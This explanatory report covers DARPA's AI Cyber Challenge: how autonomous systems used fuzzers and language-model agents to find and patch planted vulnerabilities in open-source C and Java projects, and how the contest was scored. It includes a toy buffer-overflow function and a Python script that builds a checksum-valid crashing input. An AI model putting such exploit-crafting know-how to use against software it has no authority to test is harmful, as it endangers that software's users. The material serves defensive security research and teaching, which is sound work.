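# The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: what autonomous systems found and fixed, and how far the results carry over to real software

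## The competition and the ideas needed to follow it

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year public competition to build software that finds and repairs security flaws in other software, with no human help while it runs. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced the contest in August 2023, and ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, joined as an organiser in March 2024. Forty-two teams entered, and seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 to the final, which opened on 26 June 2025. DARPA named the winners on 8 August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and awarded $4 million for first place, $3 million for second and $1.5 million for third. The organisers call a competing program a *cyber reasoning system*, or CRS.

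DARPA pointed the contest at open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and volunteers often maintain, because so much else depends on it. At the launch, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation estimate that open-source code is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, in everything from phones to electrical grids. The launch plan allowed at most five teams into the final, but DARPA (2024) took seven through, gave each $2 million and a year to improve its system, and put the total prize money at $29.5 million. A team could accept a prize only if it agreed to publish its system as open source. All seven finalists published theirs, so outsiders can now inspect and rerun them.

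DARPA enforced the ban on human help by cutting off the teams' access to their own cloud accounts when the round opened, according to its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The systems then ran alone for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final co-written by Taesoo Kim, who led the winning team. In *AIxCC* (2025), a DARPA podcast episode, Kim recalled that the team found a serious fault in its own system six hours before the deadline, and worried throughout that a single bad line of code might ruin two years of work.

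### One vulnerability from crash to patch

Take an invented program that reads address cards from files. Each card starts with the letter N, then has one byte that gives the length of a name, then the name itself. The part that reads a card might look like this in C:

```c
int parse_card(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[64];
    if (size < 2 || data[0] != 'N') return -1;
    size_t len = data[1];             /* anything from 0 to 255 */
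    if (len > size - 2) return -1;    /* is the name all there? */
    memcpy(name, data + 2, len);      /* copy it into the buffer */
    return store(name, len);
}
```

The buffer `name` is a fixed 64-byte stretch of memory. The code checks that the file contains as many bytes as the length byte states, but it never compares that length with the size of the buffer. Copying a 200-byte name therefore writes 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, over whatever the program keeps there. That can include the address of the computer's next instructions, in which case an attacker who chooses the bytes may be able to choose what the computer does next.

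A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit in ways like this. DARPA needed a definition that a machine could check, so for the final it counted a flaw as a vulnerability if some input, sent through one of the supplied entry points, made the program crash. The address-card bug meets this definition, but a mistake that lets a user skip a password check without crashing the program does not, however serious it is.

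*Fuzzing* is the standard automatic way to look for such crashes. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that make it fail. Somebody first has to write a *harness*, a small function that passes a string of bytes to one part of the project. Here the harness needs only one line, a call to `parse_card` with the fuzzer's bytes. A fuzzer can find bugs only in code that a harness reaches, so if the same project also reads calendars and no harness leads to the calendar code, the fuzzer will miss any bugs there however long it runs.

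A fuzzer that tries purely random bytes makes limited progress, since only about one input in 256 starts with an N. Modern fuzzers therefore use *coverage feedback*. The compiler adds counters to the program that record which pieces of code each input runs. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it to a collection called the *corpus* and makes new inputs by altering saved ones. So the first input that starts with an N goes into the corpus, and the fuzzer makes many later inputs from it.

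The gain is large. AIxCC followed the conventions of LLVM's libFuzzer, whose manual includes a toy program that checks for the characters "HI!" one at a time and crashes only if it finds all three. Guessing three bytes blindly would take about 16.8 million attempts on average. In the manual's sample run, the fuzzer reaches new code four times within its first 1,700 inputs, before it triggers the crash.

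The address-card bug is a little harder for a fuzzer to find, because a ten-byte name and a sixty-byte name run the same lines, so coverage doesn't show that the longer one is closer to triggering the bug. A fuzzer would still happen on a long enough name quite soon. But if the format also required a correct checksum over the whole card, nearly every altered input would fail the checksum before reaching the copy. A person who read the code could work out the checksum and write the file by hand, and several AIxCC teams used language models to do roughly that.

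An input can trigger a bug without causing a visible failure. A 70-byte name overruns the buffer by only six bytes, and if nothing uses that memory, the program may carry on. A *sanitizer* is a check compiled into the program that stops it as soon as it does something unsafe. AddressSanitizer, the usual one for C, puts a strip of forbidden memory around each buffer and halts the program as soon as it touches that strip. Java already blocks such overruns, so its sanitizers look for other dangers, such as outside input that ends up inside a system command.

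When an input halts the program, the fuzzer saves that input. For the address cards, this could be the letter N, a byte with the value 200, and then the letter A two hundred times. Those 202 bytes are a *proof of vulnerability* (PoV), an input that reproducibly crashes the program through a harness. Because the crash is reproducible, the organisers could check submissions by machine. The PoV shows that the flaw exists and that outside data can reach it. AIxCC did not ask for evidence that an attacker could do anything worse than crash the program.

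A *patch* is a change to the source code that removes the vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behaviour. One line before the copy is enough here:

```c
    if (len > sizeof(name)) return -1;
```

Suppose the patch is `if (len > 32) return -1;` instead. This also stops the crash, but the program now rejects every card with a name of 33 to 64 bytes. If the project's tests contain only short names, they still pass. A *semantically correct* patch removes the cause of the flaw and preserves the intended behaviour, but automatic tests can also accept patches that don't.

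### OSS-Fuzz

Google runs this whole procedure as a free service for open-source projects, called OSS-Fuzz. *Architecture*, a page of the service's documentation, describes the cycle. A project's maintainer or a volunteer writes harnesses and supplies instructions for building the code. Google's machines then build the project and fuzz it continuously. When they find a crash, they file a report and notify the project's owners. After the developers fix the bug, the service tests the fix and closes the report, which becomes public at that point or after 90 days, whichever comes first. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects.

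In the AIxCC semifinal, every project had its own setup, and getting a system to work with each one took a lot of engineering that had little to do with finding bugs. The organisers therefore adopted the OSS-Fuzz format for the final, so that a system that could build and fuzz one project could in principle handle them all. Zhang and colleagues list the 24 projects used for the scored tasks. They range from libexif, a photo-metadata library with 16,000 lines of code, to the network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million.

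Software is *hardened* when years of fuzzing (by OSS-Fuzz, for example), review and attack have removed most of its easier bugs. The 24 projects were hardened to different degrees, since the organisers enrolled new projects in OSS-Fuzz where they needed them.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, a decade earlier. It began with over 100 teams, which had 24 hours at the qualifying event in June 2015 to find and fix flaws in 131 programs written for the contest, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's archive. The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system built only for the contest. *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains that DECREE had no threads, signals or shared memory. It had only seven system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, while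 Linux has several hundred. The competing systems received each program as a binary, which contains machine instructions but not the source code that a human programmer would read.

The seven finalists met in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 for a game of Capture the Flag, in which each side defends its own copies of some software and tries to break into its opponents' copies. They played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to the log in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* archive. Systems earned points for protecting their own machines, finding weaknesses on the network and keeping their software working, so a clumsy patch could lower a system's score as much as a successful attack by an opponent. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the winner. Mayhem took $2 million and became the first machine invited to DEF CON's Capture the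 Flag tournament, which only humans had played until then.

### What AIxCC changed, and who competed

AIxCC kept the ban on human help, but the systems worked separately on the same tasks instead of competing directly against each other. The tasks used real C and Java projects, and the systems got the source code. This made the work easier in one way, because source code has readable names, comments and structure that a binary lacks. But real projects also brought in all the complications that DECREE had kept out, including large codebases and programs that take minutes to build.

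The other change was the arrival of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and code and can read, explain and write source code. The teams of 2016 had nothing comparable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave every finalist credits to use their models. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office behind the contest, recalled in the DARPA podcast that many competitors were sceptical of LLMs at first and expected traditional program analysis to win.

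The ranks in the table come from the scoreboard that programme manager Andrew Carney presented at the award ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The system names come from AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*.

| Rank | Team | System | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team Atlanta | Atlantis | Georgia Tech, with Samsung Research, KAIST and POSTECH |
| 2 | Trail of Bits | Buttercup | Company, New York |
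| 3 | Theori | RoboDuck | Company, United States and South Korea |
| 4 | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | FuzzingBrain | Texas A&M University |
| 5 | Shellphish | Artiphishell | Arizona State, UC Santa Barbara and Purdue |
| 6 | 42-b3yond-6ug | BugBuster | Northwestern University |
| 7 | Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Company, Minneapolis |

Some competitors had taken part in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Shellphish came third that year, and Tyler Nighswander of Theori was on the winning team. Trail of Bits noted in its survey of rival teams, *AIxCC finals* (2025), that Lacrosse entered a rebuilt version of a system almost ten years old.

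### Planted bugs and real code

Using real projects created a problem that purpose-built programs had not. Language models learn from public code and bug reports, so a model that "finds" an old bug in a well-known project may only be reproducing something from its training data. The organisers therefore copied the real projects and planted new vulnerabilities in the copies. According to Zhang and colleagues, they wrote most of these by hand and modelled them on past vulnerabilities. Because the organisers knew how many they had planted, they could also calculate what share of them a system missed. That calculation isn't possible for the real vulnerabilities in a project such as Wireshark, because nobody knows how many there are.

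Somebody chose the planted bugs and decided where to put them. Each had to be reachable from a harness, or no system could have scored on it. None had survived years of fuzzing and review in public code, as the bugs that remain in hardened software have. Together, the seven systems found most of the planted vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they also found 18 real ones in the same run, but the total number of real vulnerabilities in that code is unknown. This leaves open how much success on mostly planted bugs can tell us about unattended search in real code.

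## How the final round was run and scored

The final was in effect an experiment in which seven systems worked on the same code with the same budgets and rules. But each system ran only once, and fuzzers and language models give different results from run to run, so a small gap between two teams could be luck. The organisers also didn't enter a simple system of their own for comparison, something Zhang and colleagues suggest doing in future contests.

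### The challenges

The organisers divided the work into *challenges*. Each contained a copy of a real project, the tools for building and running it, and a deadline. They sent out the challenges in seven batches, and a system had to work on everything in a batch at once. Of the 53 challenges, 48 counted towards the score. The other five came without harnesses. DARPA treated these as optional research, in which a system could try to write its own harnesses.

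Sixteen of the scored challenges were *full scans*, modelled on the release of a new version. The system had to search the whole codebase, and a vulnerability anywhere in it counted. The other 32 were *delta scans*, modelled on maintainers accepting a proposed change. The system received the code and the change, and only vulnerabilities that the change introduced or exposed counted. DARPA's test was whether the crash could happen only after the change, so the faulty code itself could be old. For example, if a change switched on an existing feature that contained an overflow, the overflow counted because outside data could now reach it.

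The 48 challenges came from 24 projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The projects had 301 harnesses in total. nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic, had 55, while eight projects had only one each.

The organisers knew of 63 vulnerabilities in the code, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Of these, 33 were in the full scans and 30 in the delta scans. The organisers had planted most of them, but Zhang and colleagues report that a few were real flaws, either discovered during preparation or found by OSS-Fuzz and never reported. Three projects (Wireshark, the PDF library PDFBox and the office-document library POI) contained 28 of the 63, so a system that could not handle those projects would miss almost half of the known vulnerabilities. Seven projects contained none, so a system could score there only by finding a vulnerability the organisers didn't know about.

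The delta scans included no short, harmless changes, although most of the changes that developers accept are of that kind. The changes that contained a known vulnerability were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million. The final therefore gives little idea of how a system would behave on a long run of short, harmless changes.

### Budgets and restrictions

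Each team could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on commercial language models. If a system overspent either budget, its later submissions didn't count, but no team used up either budget. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams together spent about $355,000 of the $945,000 available. Team Atlanta spent the most, $103,300, and Lacrosse the least, $7,800. Some of the low totals come from systems that stopped working partway through the round.

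In the final, a running system could reach only the organisers' server, the approved language models and whatever it needed from the internet to build and run the challenges. For the semifinal, DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) allowed no internet access apart from the approved models and banned models that a team had trained or adapted itself. Teams could use such models in the final if the organisers approved them at least a week ahead.

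DARPA kept the choice of projects secret until the round began. The challenges were altered copies of public code, so a system could have located the organisers' changes by comparing a copy with the original. DARPA warned that doing this, or trying to recognise the organisers' coding style, would probably lead to disqualification. It also prohibited models that worked only as a lookup table from projects to vulnerabilities.

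### What "unattended" covered

Once the round opened, team members could not restart a crashed part of the system or hold back a bad submission. Each system had to take in the challenges, manage its own machines, divide its budget among dozens of projects and choose which findings to send to the organisers' server, with no one on the team checking them first.

Before the final, the teams spent up to two years building their systems and took part in three unscored rehearsals, which opened on 1 April, 6 May and 5 June 2025. Each rehearsal reproduced the conditions of the final, including the lockout, with more challenges and a larger budget each time. After each one, the organisers gave every team the records of its system's run, and the team repaired what had broken.

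lkmidas (2025), in *Two-year Recap*, describes these repairs from the inside, as a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug, the team behind BugBuster. In the first rehearsal, the main C fuzzers stopped halfway because their collection of saved inputs had grown too large to pack and unpack. The part that sorted crashes couldn't keep up with the fuzzers. Another part failed because one challenge contained code in a newer version of C than its compiler could read. In the second rehearsal, the system ran into the limits that AI companies place on how fast a customer may send requests, and the software that passed messages between its parts crashed under the load. The team fixed or worked around each of these faults. Without the rehearsals, the system would have met them for the first time in the final, with nobody there to help.

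Something similar had happened in the semifinal, which had no rehearsals on this scale. lkmidas recalls that the team's system scored nothing on some projects simply because it ran into errors while building them. The team concluded that stability mattered more than new techniques and spent much of the following year on testing. It collected more than 200 publicly known bugs from over 80 projects to practice on, though not all of them were usable.

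The organisers also supplied working build tools and at least one harness with every scored challenge, work that a newcomer to a project would have to do. Somebody had therefore already decided which parts of the project take in outside data and written the code to feed them. Zhang and colleagues say a fully autonomous system would still have to learn to write harnesses and handle arbitrary build systems.

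So "unattended" covers everything from receiving a project that builds and has harnesses to submitting proofs and patches for it. It doesn't cover choosing and preparing the project, or a maintainer's decision about whether to accept a patch.

### What counted as a vulnerability

DARPA defined a vulnerability in the final as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". To check a proof, the organisers ran its input through the harness the system had named and accepted the proof if the crash recurred. A crash caused by a mistake in the harness itself scored no points.

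"Crash" had a broad meaning in the final. The semifinal required a sanitizer to detect the problem, but the final accepted any reproducible crash, and lkmidas notes that this included runs in which the program took too long or used too much memory. For example, a PDF that sent the software reading it into an endless loop counted. The Java sanitizers widened the definition further by halting a program when, for instance, outside input made it open a file outside the permitted folder, which would not crash the program on its own. The 63 known vulnerabilities covered 34 types of weakness.

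The definition still leaves out much of what a human security reviewer looks for. Many flaws in access control, the use of encryption and application logic, such as the skipped password check mentioned earlier, don't cause a crash. A general-purpose sanitizer can't detect them either, because it has no information about what the program is supposed to allow. The definition also excludes flaws that depend on timing so rare that the crash doesn't recur when someone tries the input again.

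But the definition also includes crashes that may do little harm. A crash in a server may let an attacker take a service offline, while the same crash in a program that people run on their own files may be only a nuisance. Both earned the same points, so the number of vulnerabilities a system found doesn't measure how dangerous they were.

The organisers finalised the list of vulnerabilities after the round, since nobody could know beforehand what real flaws the systems would find. They pooled the proofs from all seven systems with their own and grouped those that triggered the same underlying flaw. Each group counted as one vulnerability, whether planted or real.

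### Testing patches against every team's proofs

The organisers used the same groups of proofs to test patches. DARPA accepted a patch only if it stopped every proof in the group, no matter which team had submitted the proof. In the address-card program from the previous section, for example, a name that is too long overflows a 64-byte buffer. A system might prove the flaw with a 200-byte name and then write a patch that rejects names longer than 150 bytes. The patch would stop the system's own proof, but it would fail if another team had submitted a 100-byte name, which would still crash the program. The patched program also had to build and pass the project's functional tests, which could include extra ones that the organisers had written.

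In the semifinal, a patch had to name a vulnerability that the same system had already proved, and the proof had to name the sanitizer that would detect the flaw and the code change that had introduced it. A system that was good at repairing code but poor at producing crashes could therefore earn very little. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for changing the rule. In the final, a system could score for a patch without proving the vulnerability itself, as long as another team or the organisers had a proof to test the patch with.

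The new test was stronger for vulnerabilities that several teams had proved in different ways. An incomplete patch would probably fail against varied proofs from four teams, but it could pass if only one system had proved the flaw, because the test might then consist of only one or two inputs. Whether a patch scored therefore depended partly on what the other teams submitted. Only the functional tests can catch a patch that does too much, such as the earlier one that rejects every name over 32 bytes.

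### The scoring formulas

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges. For each challenge, DARPA used this formula:

**Challenge score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)**

A system earns its vulnerability discovery score (VDS) for proofs and its program repair score (PRS) for patches. The accuracy multiplier (AM), which is between 0 and 1, lowers the score of a system that submits many wrong answers.

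SAS is the score for judging *SARIF reports*, which are alerts in a standard file format used by static-analysis tools. These tools look for suspicious code without running it, and they often raise false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 reports during the final, eight of them right and five wrong, and a system could earn points by judging which were which.

BDL is the score for *bundles*. A bundle is a submission in which a system states that a proof, a patch and a SARIF report, or any two of these, concern the same vulnerability. A maintainer who receives a crash and a patch needs to know whether the patch is meant to fix that crash.

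| Submission | Points if correct | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2τ | 0 |
| Patch | 6τ | 0 |
| Judgement on a SARIF report | 1τ | 0 |
| Bundle | half of (proof + patch) + b | the same amount, subtracted, with b = 0 |

The factor τ rewards speed. It starts at 1 when the challenge opens and falls steadily to 0.5 at the deadline:

**τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)**

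For a SARIF report, the clock starts when the organisers send it. The bonus b for linking a SARIF report correctly is 1 for a link to a proof, 2 for a link to a patch and 3 for both.

The accuracy multiplier depends on r, the share of accurate submissions among all those that count for this purpose:

**AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴**

Submissions that score count as accurate. Inaccurate submissions are proofs that don't reproduce, patches that fix nothing or break the build, wrong judgements, wrong bundles, and extra patches for a vulnerability the system has already fixed. A second proof of the same vulnerability doesn't affect r, and neither does a patch that builds but fails the functional tests. DARPA reasoned that developers normally revise a patch after it fails a test, so a system should be free to do the same.

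Suppose a system proves a vulnerability with three quarters of the time remaining. Then τ is 0.5 + 0.75/2 = 0.875, and the proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. With half the time remaining, the system submits a correct patch. Now τ is 0.75, and the patch earns 4.5 points. The system also bundles the proof and patch, which earns half their combined score, or 3.125 points. All three submissions are accurate, so AM is 1 and the system keeps the full total of 9.375 points.

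If the system also submits one patch that fixes nothing, three of its four submissions are accurate, so r is 0.75, AM is about 0.996, and the score drops only to about 9.34. With nine such patches, three of twelve submissions are accurate, so r falls to 0.25, AM to about 0.684, and the score to about 6.41.

A wrong bundle carries a much larger penalty. If the system had paired its proof with a correct patch for some other vulnerability, it would have lost 3.125 points instead of gaining them. With the small accuracy penalty, that would have left it with about 3.09 points.

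### What the scoring rewarded

The scoring formulas gave more weight to repair than to discovery. A system that proved a vulnerability the moment a challenge opened would earn 2 points, or 12 if it also immediately patched the flaw and bundled the patch with the proof. The semifinal had also given more weight to patches.

The scoring rules also favoured submitting early over checking carefully. Delaying a correct patch by another tenth of the time allowed lowers the score by 0.3 points, plus 0.15 from the bundle. In the example above, one bad patch lowers it by less than 0.04.

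For the same reason, guessing was a good strategy. Suppose the system in the example could submit a speculative patch at the halfway point for a second vulnerability that it suspects but has no proof of. A correct patch would add 4.5 points, and a wrong one would subtract about 0.04, so submitting it raises the expected score if its chance of success is above roughly 0.8%. Even after eight failed patches, a ninth is worth trying if its chance is above about 7%.

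DARPA meant the multiplier to discourage brute-force guessing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers kept the penalty mild for the first few errors so that teams would feel free to try new techniques. That is sensible in a research contest, but a volunteer maintainer would have to read and reject each bad patch, which reduces the value of a good one by far more than a few hundredths of a point. Unlike in the semifinal, where a single multiplier covered a team's whole run, the penalty applied to each challenge separately, so bad submissions on one challenge did not reduce the points from the others.

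The rules on surplus patches caused the teams more trouble. Two crashes that look different can come from the same flaw, and a system that patches both has submitted one patch too many. DARPA issued the final version of its rules, with clarifications on duplicates, on 6 June 2025, the day after the last rehearsal opened and 20 days before the final. lkmidas recalls that the team then added two components to BugBuster to avoid surplus patches, so close to the deadline that they were very hard to test properly. Some of the differences between teams' scores may therefore come from how well the teams adapted to the rules.

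The scoring formulas did not account for difficulty. An overflow that a fuzzer hits within a minute earned as much as one that requires a correctly encrypted message to reach. The semifinal gave a bonus for finding and fixing many different types of weakness, but the final did not. Since the points from all 48 challenges were added together, the surest way to a high score was to keep working for the full 143 hours and deal with the ordinary bugs in as many projects as possible.

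## How the systems search for vulnerabilities

All seven systems ran the standard OSS-Fuzz fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java, on many machines at once. Most also used language models in two ways. In a *fuzzing pipeline*, a fuzzer searches and models supply it with better inputs. In a *model-led pipeline*, a model reads the source code, picks a suspicious place and tries to write an input that makes the program crash there. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the code of every finalist, found both pipelines in five systems. The other two, BugBuster and Lacrosse, relied on their fuzzers to produce proofs.

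### Fuzzing with help from language models

A fuzzer that starts without examples has to discover a file format by trial and error. Five teams avoided some of this by collecting sample files from GitHub and public fuzzing projects before the final. They didn't know which projects DARPA would choose, so their systems had to match samples to harnesses during the round. RoboDuck compared how much code the samples covered. Atlantis identified the format a harness expected, so that a harness for a PDF reader, for example, would receive PDF files.

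Six teams also had models create starting inputs. The model reads the harness, infers what kind of data it takes and, in most of these systems, writes a Python script that produces the inputs. Models are poor at writing raw bytes, but a script can count the length of a field or calculate a checksum exactly, and one script can produce many different inputs.

A fuzzer tries an enormous number of inputs in the time a model needs to answer one request, so it makes sense to save the models for places where the fuzzer is stuck. Coverage typically grows fast and then stalls, because the remaining code lies behind conditions that random changes almost never satisfy. In *Branch Flipper*, Theori's Youngjoong Kim describes how RoboDuck dealt with this. The system looks for a function the fuzzer has reached that calls one it has never reached, since some condition between the two must be in the way.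 It takes a saved input that reaches the first function and so already satisfies all the earlier conditions. A decoder that a model wrote for this format turns the bytes into labelled fields. The model then reads the blocking condition, looks up any other code it needs, and writes a Python script to generate a modified input. The system runs that input and checks the coverage. If the program still takes the wrong branch, the model tries again with debugging tools.

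The decoders were a weak point. Kim shows two, for the web server nginx and the image library libpng, in which the model passed the bytes through unchanged instead of describing the format. Even so, Theori (2025) reports that this part of the system commonly reached new code in projects where the starting samples had stopped doing so.

Some teams gave their fuzzers dictionaries or grammars. A *dictionary* is a list of words or byte sequences that the fuzzer inserts into its inputs, such as the keywords of a database language. A *grammar* is a set of rules for building valid inputs, so the fuzzer can vary the contents of a file without breaking its structure. Shellphish's Grammar Guy component had a model write a grammar, checked which code the fuzzer had not reached, and had the model revise the grammar to reach it.

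Shellphish was also the only team whose models added hints to the program about what the fuzzer should count as progress. In the address-card program from the opening section, longer names don't increase coverage, but a hint can make the fuzzer count them as progress and so move towards the overflow.

Different fuzzers do well on different programs, so Team Atlanta ran three general-purpose fuzzers, libFuzzer, AFL++ and LibAFL, side by side on C projects. One component collected the inputs they found, removed those that added nothing, and sent the rest back to all three (Kim, Han et al., 2025, *ATLANTIS*). If AFL++ got past a difficult header check, the others could continue from there. This setup required extra builds, because each fuzzer needs its own version of the program. Every system except FuzzingBrain shared inputs between its fuzzers in some way.

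Ordinary coverage feedback gives equal weight to all newly reached code. *Directed fuzzing* instead picks a target, measures how close each run comes to it, and spends more effort on the inputs that come closest. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) lists checking patches and reproducing known bugs among the technique's usual purposes. Only Atlantis and BugBuster used it, though it seems well suited to delta scans, where the changed code is the target. According to Zhang and colleagues, every delta-scan vulnerability those two systems found was also found by at least one system without directed fuzzing. They attribute most of the success on delta scans to the models' ability to read the change and reason about it.

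*Concolic execution* (from "concrete" and "symbolic") calculates inputs instead of guessing them. The program runs on a concrete input while a tool records every condition it meets as an equation about the input's bytes. A solver then looks for bytes that satisfy the same conditions up to some point and reverse the next one. If a card starting with M fails the test for the letter N, the solver can work out that the first byte should be 78, the code for N. The method is slow, and the equations can become too hard to solve after a complicated calculation such as encryption. Team Atlanta was the only finalist to use it, with an existing tool, SymCC, for C and its own engine for Java.

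### Search led by a model

The model-led pipeline usually starts with a list of *bug candidates*, places in the code that might contain a vulnerability. RoboDuck built its list partly with Infer, a static-analysis tool that reports operations it can't prove safe. In Theori's setup, about 99.9% of those reports were false alarms. RoboDuck also had two different models read the code, one function at a time and also in large chunks of several related files, to catch bugs that depend on how functions interact. Other teams used static analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep, or lists of functions that are dangerous to call with outside data.

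A list like this is useful only after most of the reports have been discarded, and RoboDuck did that in two stages. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. RoboDuck asked a model to label each report "likely" or "unlikely" and used the probabilities of those labels to rank the reports. It could then place a report labeled "likely" with a probability of 0.97 above one given the same label with a probability of 0.55. It repeated the question several times because the probabilities varied slightly between requests.

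The reports with the best scores went to an *agent*, a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a code search, reads the result and chooses its next step. The agent examined the source code and decided whether each report was right. Theori says that scoring a report cost about $0.001 and an agent's review about $0.50, and it sent at most the top 20% of reports to the agent. For 10,000 reports, that comes to $10 for scoring and up to $1,000 for reviews, compared with $5,000 for reviewing them all. The organisers' $50,000 model budget averaged roughly $940 per challenge, so even $1,010 would have been too much to spend on every project. RoboDuck also set a spending limit for each task.

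Shellphish and Lacrosse ranked candidates by weighted vote. Lacrosse combined the votes of several models, while Shellphish also counted the results of static-analysis tools. FuzzingBrain first discarded functions that no harness could reach, which typically cut thousands of functions to a manageable number, then used models to rank the rest. Buttercup's agent looked for a vulnerability and tried to prove it in the same task, without keeping a list of candidates.

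Once a system suspects a vulnerability, it needs an input that crashes the program. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu et al., 2025) describes a simple way to find one in delta scans. The system sends a model the code change, the harness and some advice about the type of bug, and asks for a Python script that writes an input file. It runs the script and passes the file to the harness. If nothing crashes, the model receives the program's output and a summary of which branches the program took, then tries again. By default, the system switches to the next model after five failed attempts.

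Some more elaborate versions gave the model a *call path*, the chain of function calls that leads from the harness to the suspicious code. The path shows which conditions the input must satisfy along the way. FuzzingBrain's more advanced strategies wrote a separate request for each path, up to 20. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also gave the model a debugger, which can pause the program at a chosen line and show the values it is working with.

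A long investigation can fill a model's context window, much of it with irrelevant code. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) explains how RoboDuck avoided this. Its main agent delegated questions about the source code to one helper and questions about failed attempts to another, and received only their answers. A third helper wrote an encoder, a Python function that converts meaningful values, such as a user name and a password, into the bytes the harness takes as input. RoboDuck tested the encoder separately and reused it for every bug reached through that harness. If the main agent kept failing, the system prompted it to propose three hypotheses about the cause and check each one in the debugger.

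Running the faulty line is often not enough to cause a crash. In the address-card program, a card with a ten-byte name runs the unsafe copy and does no harm. An input must have the right format and meet every condition along the path to reach the line, and it triggers the flaw only if the program has certain values at that point. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell used one step to produce an input that reached the suspicious line and another to alter that input until the program crashed.

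This split also made it easier to combine the two pipelines, because an input that reaches the right line is useful even if it doesn't crash the program. All five systems that had models write proofs passed the models' inputs to their fuzzers, including the inputs that failed. For example, a 60-byte name doesn't overflow the buffer, but a fuzzer that starts from it may soon try 70 bytes. Theori saw fuzzers start from a model's failed attempts and reach the crash before the model did. Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also gave their models information from the fuzzers. This included which code the fuzzers could already reach, and inputs that had reached a suspicious line without triggering a crash, which the models could use as starting points.

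### From a code change to a proof

An invented delta scan shows how these parts work together. No single system did everything in exactly this way. Suppose the maintainers of the address-card program have fixed the original overflow and now receive a change that makes the files smaller. A card may start with P and store its name in packed form, as pairs of bytes that give a number of repetitions and then a letter. A four-byte checksum protects the packed data. The change adds a line to `parse_card` that passes such cards to a new function:

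```c
int parse_packed(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[64];
    size_t used = 0;
    if (size < 5) return -1;
    if (read_u32(data + 1) != crc32(data + 5, size - 5)) return -1;
    if (size - 5 > sizeof(name)) return -1;   /* does the name fit? */
    for (size_t i = 5; i + 1 < size; i += 2) {
        memset(name + used, data[i + 1], data[i]);   /* repeat a letter */
        used += data[i];
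    }
    return store(name, used);
}
```

The programmer checked that the packed name fits into the buffer. But the unpacked name can be far longer, since two bytes can encode 200 copies of the letter A.

The system builds the program with AddressSanitizer and starts its fuzzers. They soon produce a card that starts with P, but their random changes keep giving cards the wrong checksum.

Meanwhile an agent reads the change. RoboDuck ran two agents in parallel, one with the full change and one with a version that left out code the compiler wouldn't use. Theori had them state which function and file contained the flaw, what caused it and what conditions an input must meet to trigger it. It asked for the conditions mainly to make the model consider whether outside data could trigger the bug at all. In this example, the agent names `parse_packed` and writes that the card must start with P, have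 a valid checksum and unpack to more than 64 bytes. Static analysis supplies the call path from the harness through `parse_card` to `parse_packed`.

A second agent now tries to write the card. Its first script calculates the checksum over the whole card instead of the packed part. Nothing crashes, and the coverage shows that the program stopped at the checksum comparison. After a look in the debugger, the agent corrects the calculation and asks for ten repetitions of the letter A. This card reaches the `memset` line, but ten letters fit easily. The agent raises the number to 200:

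```python
import struct, zlib
packed = bytes([200]) + b"A"        # repeat the letter A 200 times
check = struct.pack("<I", zlib.crc32(packed))
with open("x.bin", "wb") as f:
    f.write(b"P" + check + packed)
```

The script writes a seven-byte file. When the system passes the file to the harness, the program tries to write 200 bytes into a 64-byte buffer, and AddressSanitizer stops it.

The card with ten letters would have been of limited help to a fuzzer, because changing the number of repetitions also makes the checksum wrong. Team Atlanta had models write *generators* as well as single inputs. A generator for this format could produce thousands of different cards, each with the right checksum.

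Before submitting a proof, Atlantis ran it again in an environment identical to the organisers'. For a delta scan, it also checked that the proof didn't crash the version without the change. The old address-card program rejects every card that starts with P, so the seven-byte file doesn't crash it and also passes this test. If the crash was new, Atlantis submitted the proof immediately, because the proof's value fell with every minute.

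### Recognising duplicate crashes

After the first crash, a fuzzer tends to produce many more with the same cause. To identify these duplicates, most systems compared *stack traces*, which list the functions that were running when the program stopped, starting with the innermost. For the packed card, the list is `memset`, `parse_packed`, `parse_card` and the harness. A card that repeats the letter B 90 times gives the same list, so the system can discard it.

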